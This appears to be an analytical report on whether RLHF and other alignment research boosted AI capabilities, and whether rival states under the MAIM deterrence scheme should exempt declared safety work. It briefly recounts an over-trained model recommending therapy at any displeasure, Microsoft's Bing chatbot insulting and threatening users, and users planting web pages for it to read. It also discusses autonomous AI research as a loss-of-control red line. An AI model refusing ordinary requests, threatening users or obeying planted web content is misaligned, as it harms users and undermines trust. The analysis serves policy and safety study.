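# Capability gains from past alignment research and the case for refusing a safety exemption

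## What a safety exemption is and why past spillovers matter to it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. A safety exemption is a hypothetical rule that would protect this research in a contest between states. If a government or company declared a project to be safety or alignment research, it would not provoke a deterrent response from a rival or fall under a ban on AI research, if states ever agreed on one. The idea comes up because some strategists expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and a threat broad enough to cover those projects might also cover the people trying to make AI safe.

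Suppose state A announces a large alignment programme. The programme will use A's frontier models, the most capable ones it has, in the same data centres where A's companies train new ones, and many of the staff will come from those companies. The intelligence services of state B, A's main rival, have read the announcement and can see the buildings, the power lines and perhaps some of the code. B must decide whether to leave the programme alone because of its stated purpose. The decision would be fairly easy if alignment research only made AI safer, since an accident with A's AI could hurt B too. But several methods that researchers devised for safety also made AI more capable, more useful or more profitable. Such a gain is called a capability spillover, and B needs to know how often declared safety work has produced one and how large the gains were.

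### The MAIM proposal

The best-known scheme of threats against AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the premise that superintelligence would vastly exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built it and kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, itself included. Other states therefore have reason, for their own survival, to stop the project before it finishes. MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and climbs through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities.

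Much of the MAIM argument is a forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default, the condition states will be in once they notice how easily they can wreck each other's projects, and in an appendix it denies advocating attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the argument in much the same way, as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore use force to keep rivals from racing to superintelligence.

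The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can answer a first strike with a ruinous second one, but the two are only loosely alike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, say that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption. MAD is triggered by an event that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM is triggered by B's opinion of A's project, and B may act before A has done anything to it. MAIM therefore depends mostly on how B sorts projects into dangerous and harmless ones, and an exemption is a rule about that sorting. Every capable rival would also have to adopt the exemption. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to lose its project if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable, so a promise from B does little for A if state C has made none.

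Critics dispute several steps of the argument. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a state that built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks) would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a well-funded project might use its own AI systems to find and fix security bugs until cyberattacks stopped working. Ballistic attack would then be the only credible threat, making the standoff dangerously unstable. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can watch each other's progress reliably enough. If these critics are right, deterrence may never take the form described in the MAIM proposal. A safety exemption would then have less to protect research from,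 though the question of whether to grant one would return with any international ban on AI research.

A red line is an activity that a state says or implies would provoke a response. MAIM's main red line is "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja, quoting the original paper, define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". A huge fleet of AI systems would engineer the next generation of AI with hardly any human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's practice, in which people still run the research and AI helps them. They chose this red line because research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals never close, and because people would have the least control over the results at that stage.

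The critic David Abecassis objected that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years, and that if it does turn out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections and other kinds of transparency to enforce earlier red lines with wider margins. They also defend some vagueness about where red lines are. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival seems willing to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI deterrence can start from similar ambiguity, while governments keep talking to settle how each would respond to particular developments. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not deter anyone.

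### What MAIM leaves alone

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not exempt safety research. In its most relevant passage, it asks states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, but the acceptable use it names is consumer-facing AI services, such as chatbots, and not research. Its conclusion also allows for a recursion, provided that it goes slowly and several states supervise it together. The appendix answers questions about alignment, including whether safety work adds to capability, and grants no exemption there either.

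The omission matters less than it might seem, because the red line is defined by what a team does, whatever its purpose. A team that studies a model's behaviour with some help from AI tools does not cross it. Most conventional alignment research would therefore need no exemption from MAIM as written. An exemption would begin to matter for automated alignment research, in which AI systems design and test methods for controlling their successors, since that can come very close to a recursion or be one. It would matter more widely if states moved to earlier red lines, such as a limit on large training experiments, which would cover a lot of alignment work on frontier models. And as long as the lines stay vague, A cannot be sure in advance how B will interpret a programme near one, so even a cautious A might want B to promise an exemption.

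Hendrycks and Khoja give one reason to doubt that B would give it. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They are discussing a finished system, which is a bigger matter than a research programme. Still, if B does not believe A about what A will do with its AI, B has little reason to believe A about why A is building it.

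Alignment research, if it works, makes A's AI less likely to escape A's control and more likely to do what A wants. That eases B's fear that the AI will escape, but increases its fear of what A will do with it. B could object to A's alignment programme on the second ground even if the programme had no spillover, so evidence about past spillovers cannot answer that objection. The evidence bears on the narrower question of whether work done in the name of safety also moves A towards the capabilities that B wants to prevent.

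No safety exemption exists today, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a red line on AI research from which to exempt anything. The two governments have only begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that September's summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The positions reported that week in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) suggest that an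 international research ban is even further off.

In August 2026, CNAS recommended that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. This suggests that sabotage is still only an idea under consideration.

### Four kinds of spillover

"Alignment research advances capabilities" can mean quite different things, and a rival has different reasons to care about each of them.

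A capability gain can mean that a model can now do something it could not do before, however skilfully anyone prompted it. It can also mean that an ability the older model already had has become easier to use. Ordinary users could not get at that ability reliably, because the older model rambled, ignored the instruction, or answered well only one time in five. The usual example of this second kind of gain is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. A rough test for telling the two apart is to give skilled people as many attempts as they like with the older model. If they can match the new one, the safety method made existing competence easier to use. Otherwise, it probably added new competence.

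The usefulness gain matters because an ability that nobody can reliably call on has little economic or military value. To B, a method that makes such an ability dependable may matter as much as a new ability would. But the gain doesn't show that the method extended the limit of what A's models can do, which is what B would watch if it feared a recursion.

A safety method can have spillovers through investment and competition even if it doesn't change a model's abilities. Suppose the method makes AI pleasant enough to sell. Customers pay for it, investors fund more chips and staff, other companies rush to release similar products, and capabilities rise faster across the industry. This effect could be larger than the method's effect on any single model, but it is much harder to trace because people invest in AI for many reasons at once.

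Finally, safety work can produce AI systems that do research. Alignment researchers may build systems to read papers, write code and run experiments for them, and those systems can probably do much of the same work for capability research. This spillover comes closest to MAIM's red line. A state that had fully automated its alignment research would have most of what it needed for an intelligence recursion, and could start one largely by assigning its systems to capability research instead.

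The size of a spillover always depends on the counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If capability researchers would have found the same method nine months later, the spillover from the safety research is nine months of earlier use. That can still matter a lot in a race, but it is much less than the method's total effect.

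A spillover's effect on B's fears also depends on who receives the gain. When A's researchers publish a method, B's companies can use it, so A may end up no further ahead than before. A published spillover therefore adds little to B's fear of domination, but it can still add to the fear that somebody loses control, because it advances everyone's capabilities. A spillover that A keeps to itself adds to both fears.

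### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who cite past spillovers against an exemption might be arguing for either of two claims. The weaker claim is that a rival may refuse a blanket exemption. The stronger claim is that a rival should treat every declared alignment programme as capability development. Writers can easily argue for the weaker claim and then write as if they had established the stronger one.

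If B refuses an exemption, it judges A's alignment programme by the same red lines as any other project, which does not in itself mean attacking it. A might run two programmes with "alignment" in the title. In one, forty researchers study how an already released model represents false statements. In the other, a data centre full of AI agents designs, trains and tests successor models around the clock, with hardly any human involvement, in search of a training method that makes them obedient. Under a blanket exemption, B must tolerate both. Without one, B still leaves the forty researchers alone, since nothing they do resembles a recursion, but it responds to the data centre because that programme is a recursion, even if A calls it alignment research.

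If the red line is sharp, the strong claim adds less than one might expect. Ordinary capability development is also permissible below the line, so B could regard the forty researchers as capability developers and still do nothing about them. But B would include the programme's staff, chips and results in its estimate of A's progress, and would give A no credit for the stated purpose. Where red lines are vague or depend on the total scale of a state's effort, B would therefore escalate sooner.

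The two claims also need different evidence. Let *q* be B's estimate of the chance that a given programme brings A materially closer to a capability that B considers intolerable. The weak claim holds as long as *q* is more than negligible for some declared alignment programmes and B cannot tell beforehand which ones. An exemption is a promise not to intervene whatever the programme yields, so a few large spillovers could make it a bad promise.

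The strong claim holds only if *q* is the same for a programme that B knows to be alignment research as for a capability programme with the same budget, staff and chips. For this to be true, either spillovers from safety work must be about as frequent and as large as the gains from work aimed directly at capability, or the label must be so easy to fake that B could learn nothing from it. A safety project that added nothing to capability is therefore compatible with the weak claim, but it counts against the strong one if B could have recognized it for what it was at the time.

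## How training on human preferences made language models useful

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers who gave AI safety as a reason for their work developed RLHF from an experiment with simulated robots into a way to get language models to do what customers asked. Their papers record this motive and the measured results, so we can tell fairly precisely what kind of gain this was and how much of it should worry a rival such as state B.

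### The safety motive

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more frequent. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write the rule for scrambling an egg, and a robot trained on a rough version may score well without scrambling the egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this difficulty with worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". The team, which worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, let people supply the goal instead. A person watched two one- to two-second clips of simulated behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward. About an hour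 of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The same introduction gives a second reason, unrelated to safety. Many useful tasks lack a clear reward rule, and a way around that would greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning. A capability gain was therefore foreseeable at the time.

OpenAI then applied the idea to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using methods "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes than inventing a fact in a summary, which does little harm and is easy to catch. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a model trained with this method, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network),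 to those Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries, which cover more, explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

Two papers from 2022 extended training on human preferences from summaries to general assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team, as part of a "research program to align AI systems with human intentions". At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to "train AI agents that are helpful, honest, and harmless", as they wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

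By then the safety goal had nearly merged with the commercial one. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI customers who were trying earlier versions on a web page. The training put helpfulness to the user first, even when a customer's request was harmful. InstructGPT became better at following instructions, including bad ones, and when researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, it wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3, the model OpenAI had built it from.

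### The algorithm

Training on human preferences starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Because the model continues text, it may continue a request instead of answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts, a plausible continuation if the request came from a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT started telling the story.

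About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text.

For another 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's replies. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of replies, so ranking nine replies gives 36 comparisons. Ranking replies is easier than writing them, and people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written.

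**The reward model.** A second network reads a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Its training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise contests into scores, much as chess ratings do. If the labeller preferred reply A to reply B, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

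The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Reply A explains it in three sentences, while reply B turns into a list of other questions. The labeller picks A. Early in training, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance of A winning is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been −log 0.27 = 1.31, and training would have pushed A's score down and B's score up more strongly. With A picked, widening the gap to 2 raises the predicted chance to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change it.

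**Reinforcement learning with a penalty.** The fine-tuned model now writes replies to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores each reply. No person needs to look at them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ]

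Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the reply, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average log ratio over replies from the model in training is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose β = 0.2 and the model has produced a gushing reply, C, which the reward model overrates at 1.5. If the model has become 20 times as likely to write C as the starting model was, the penalty is 0.2 × log 20 = 0.60, which leaves C with 0.90. The plain explanation, A, still scores 1.2. The model has become only twice as likely to write it, so the penalty is 0.14, which leaves A with 1.06. A now scores higher than C, but without the penalty C would have scored higher.

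The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from replies that resemble the starting model's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model from settling on one kind of answer. The penalty may matter less than these reasons suggest, since Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001 and thought they might have been able to drop it. They put more emphasis on repeating the training, which they did roughly every week with new comparisons collected on the latest models.

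### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from text the user supplied.

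The comparison between the small model and the large one is easy to overinterpret. Nearly half of the prompts, which were the sort that customers sent, asked for open-ended writing. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, where more knowledge would help most. The small model was better than GPT-3 at working out what the user wanted and doing it, though it was no more knowledgeable. That ability evidently mattered more to these labellers than a hundredfold increase in size.

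The gain also took little computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 for supervised training and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the computation for pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, so a company could have reason to do it even without caring about safety.

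However, after reinforcement learning the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. These were SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and translation from French to English. These losses are a measure of the alignment tax. Raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. It worked better to add a term to the objective that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. This reduced the losses on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with hardly any effect on what labellers preferred. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained somewhat below GPT-3's.

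OpenAI's researchers had a safety reason to care about the alignment tax. If an aligned model does worse at tasks people value, people will use the unaligned one, so a method with a high tax may never be adopted. But this also gives alignment researchers an incentive to look for methods that make models more attractive, and the best-known safety methods will mostly be of that kind. RLHF's fame is therefore poor evidence of how often safety work in general improves capabilities.

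### From tax to bonus

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that the tax depended on size. RLHF lowered the average score on a set of standard benchmarks for models below about 10 billion parameters, in some cases severely. For the 13 and 52 billion parameter models, it raised the average when the prompt contained only the question and left it about the same when the prompt also contained a few worked examples. The large models got worse only on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Bai and colleagues wrote that, for large models, the answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities "seems to be an almost-categorical no".

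They note that nearly all the human comparisons were of replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from judgements of text quite unlike their own. That mismatch may have caused some of the tax on small models.

The two halves of the training also contributed unequally to the bonus. Models became pleasant to use mostly because they were trained to help. Training them to be harmless, the part of RLHF closest to what most people mean by safety, if anything made them less pleasant to use. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two goals conflicted. Models trained only to be helpful were judged more helpful than models trained to be both. Some earlier versions, over-trained on harmlessness, had recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues expected this tension to persist,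 with caution reducing performance somewhat at the margin.

### New competence or easier access?

The 2022 papers come close to testing whether skilled users can get the older model to match the new one, which is the rough test from the previous section.

Two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts. With the best text, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%, still well above parity. In one example from the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 already answered a question about a piece of code correctly about half the time. The benchmark gain Anthropic found from RLHF disappeared when the base model's prompt included a few worked examples, as one would expect if RLHF had mostly saved users from having to supply them.

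Bai and colleagues ran RLHF on a model already trained on Python code, using comparisons that contained almost no code. The resulting model modestly outperformed the original on a set of programming problems, whether each model had one attempt per problem or a hundred. But the original did slightly better than the RLHF version when its prompt included a couple of code examples. Even a hundred attempts without those examples had underestimated the original's ability, so the RLHF version's gains are not clear evidence of new competence.

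Bai and colleagues raised the question themselves, calling it "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They noticed that for much of training, the reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. One would expect this pattern from small adjustments to that model, and it resembles the effect of drawing many replies from it and keeping the best. They tentatively suggested that training in this range narrows the model towards things it could already do.

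Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how hard it is to access a model's abilities. They looked for the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a target score in mathematics, translation or instruction following. Pretrained models could already perform strongly, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training (everything that follows pretraining, including RLHF), the same performance needed a program several orders of magnitude shorter. For some tasks and models, about 150 kilobytes was enough.

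This fits the access view, but a program of a few gigabytes is a large fraction of the size of the models in question and can carry a lot of new information. It is a stretch to say that a pretrained model "already has" an ability that takes a gigabyte to unlock. *Represented but misread* (2026) also cites a finding that the gains from fine-tuning keep growing with more data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training mainly teaches format. In the paper's experiments, some models had less of the relevant information available at the point of answering after post-training, so post-training can make access harder as well as easier.

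Most of the recent argument about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities concerns a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models scored much higher with one attempt, but the base models matched and then surpassed them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Of 25 hard problems that a base model had solved, it had solved 24 at least once by valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not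 explain the result. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones and loses some.

Others disagree. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the 2025 study ProRL, which argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not, even with extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at simple steps until it can chain them into solutions that were absent before.

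The way RLVR works suggests why results differ. Common versions compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that did better than average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by first training on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near or just past the student's limit, and then applying reinforcement learning, for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The method did extend the student's limit, but some of the gain came from the teacher's solutions.

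Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that what reinforcement learning can teach a model depends on what the base model can already do. If complete solutions already appear in its samples, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If the model can do each step but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided something produces the first successes. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. Qu's tests on three small models supported the second case. Models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when no full solution appeared in training, and a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps fixed this.

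RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 best fits the case in which reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the model already has. The model had already learned from demonstrations to answer in roughly the right way, the reinforcement learning was short, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. This conclusion is an inference from experiments with another kind of reward, mostly on models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also warns that a better score after reinforcement learning does not alone show whether training created an ability or brought one out. Still, the 2022 evidence supports the same conclusion, and RLHF most likely served mainly to give people access to competence that pretraining had already produced.

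Easier access helps A more when it is hard to tell which of a hundred attempts succeeded. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check them. For a legal memo or an intelligence summary, someone has to read all hundred, so a model that gets it right the first time is far more useful than one that could get it right in principle. If B mainly fears intelligence recursion, though, this evidence gives it less reason to worry.

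### RLHF in current training

RLHF is now one of several training stages, and it is no longer the main one for the abilities that most concern a rival. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says RLHF is used to make models helpful and safe, and calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says preference tuning gives a model "taste" and notes that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work when they can check the results automatically.

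RLHF is still part of the routine maintenance of AI products. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep updating the preference data and reward models, and AI systems can supply some of the preferences that once came from people. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses RLHF as its final stage. The 75,815 prompts for that stage come from the dataset that Anthropic released with its 2022 work, and an open reward model does all the scoring. Before the developers filtered those prompts, training on them noticeably damaged the model's coding, so the alignment tax has not disappeared. The recipe also shows how widely the gain has spread, since anyone in any country can reuse Anthropic's prompts.

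RLHF's more plausible contribution to RLVR was practice in applying reinforcement learning to large models. In 2022 Bai and colleagues wrote that they had little experience of doing this with large generative models, and they reported trouble keeping the training stable. Running RLHF gave companies a commercial reason to solve such problems before reasoning models needed the same skills, though how many months that saved is unknown. One could argue for a larger spillover because RLVR and RLHF share a training loop, in which the model writes replies, something scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm, and rewards that need no human judge developed separately. Stiennon and colleagues cite much earlier research that used reinforcement learning to raise automatic scores for summaries and translations.

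## How much ChatGPT owed to the technique, and the AI race to ChatGPT

Even if RLHF mostly made models' existing abilities easier to use, it could have sped up AI a great deal by making those abilities easy to sell. Critics usually argue that RLHF made ChatGPT good enough to release, that ChatGPT brought money and competitors into AI, and that this brought powerful AI closer. Any of these steps could be wrong. ChatGPT might have succeeded without RLHF, the money might have come a few months later anyway, or most of it might have gone into products that do little to advance the most capable models.

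The most detailed argument about this took place on the forum LessWrong in early 2023. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study those problems and move on to more ambitious methods. He thought this did little harm because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", imitation learning worked nearly as well, and safety researchers were a small group who weren't trying to speed anything up. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and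 had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of its success came from RLHF. He also recalled warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano, he said, had answered that if he were right, more capability researchers would already be working on it, though Habryka allowed that he might have misremembered. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do RLHF eventually.

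### What made ChatGPT succeed

Much besides RLHF had changed since GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data before several rounds of RLHF. It then released the model on a free web page, whereas it had aimed the earlier models at software developers.

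Two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, allow a closer comparison because both started from GPT-3.5. OpenAI tuned the first by supervised training on the replies that human reviewers had rated highest, and the second by RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested real but modest differences between them. A commenter who used the models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one after that. Another commenter got unimpressive results from text-davinci-002 in a few small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the day it came out.

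OpenAI may have changed the data as well as the method between these two models, so RLHF may not account for even the modest gain. However, text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have had without research on human preferences. The reinforcement learning step seems to have added little, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the human judgements added.

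Average scores on ordinary tasks may also miss what mattered most to a company with a reputation to protect, which was how often the model gave bad replies. One commenter guessed that RLHF made a bigger difference to this than to the quality of the good replies, which it improved only modestly. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews with four of the people responsible for ChatGPT, offers some support for this guess. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's habit of refusing requests came from its training on human preferences, and she mentioned this when explaining why the team had felt comfortable releasing it. According to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), the team was also worried about Galactica, a model that Facebook's parent company had just taken offline because it generated false research.

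ChatGPT's builders give RLHF less credit than Habryka did. In Heaven's interviews, John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, said its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of earlier models, but it was more accessible and usable. Liam Fedus said the conversational data had made a big positive difference. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", which is a point in RLHF's favour, but he also said "we don't know" why it had gone viral.

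Schulman came close to answering the counterfactual question a year later, when Patel asked him in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," he said. An outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but one round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own replies and train it on the edits, over several rounds, which he said looks "a bit more like RL". He also thought a chat window on top of OpenAI's latest instruction-following model would have come decently close, though that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

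His answer partly supports both sides. It backs Christiano's view that other methods could have produced much the same product, but those methods would have taken real work and still used the main idea of RLHF, which is to have people judge what the model writes. Teaching materials now tend to give RLHF more of the credit. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, for example, credits it with making ChatGPT a product that "people could actually use every day". The people who built ChatGPT had several changes to choose from and, as far as they have said, never tested the public's reaction to each one separately.

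### The Bing chatbot as a natural experiment

In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, built on a newer OpenAI model. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. The independent researcher Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If Gwern was right, Habryka thought, Sydney was the missing evidence of what a company got from the next best method, and he considered the result "economically unviable". He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would keep failing much more badly than ChatGPT.

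The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Gwern was an outsider. In a statement quoted by Heaven, OpenAI said that Microsoft had customized the model for search and that it "incorporates advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5". Those advancements could include RLHF, but OpenAI didn't explain in the statement how the model was trained. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which the commenter had not seen in text-davinci-002 or an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not face at the time. And Microsoft kept the chatbot running, with limits on the length of conversations, so "unviable" was too strong. Sydney does make it more plausible that a company could have released a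 badly behaved chatbot without good feedback training, but it doesn't show that only RLHF would have prevented this.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Even if RLHF did matter to ChatGPT, its effect on the pace of AI depends on how soon another team would have found the same method, or one nearly as good. Christiano expected that this would not have taken long. He thought Schulman's team, which specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have arrived at RLHF or "something else equally good". Schulman has since confirmed that GPT-3 prompted his team's change of direction. Several groups were also fine-tuning models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning. Google already had two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, though TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* notes that people used them for fun and not for practical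 work.

Habryka replied that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was almost two and a half years, which helps his argument. He also said that no other lab focused on capabilities had started its own RLHF programme, apart from Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. This overlooks DeepMind, which had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022, although Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Sparrow, had earlier led the RLHF work at OpenAI. Researchers elsewhere were slow to see the appeal. The Meta team that built the open model Llama 2 in 2023 doubted reinforcement learning until it proved effective and cheap. Habryka suspected that Schulman, who had safety motives of his own, would have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this, because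 he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

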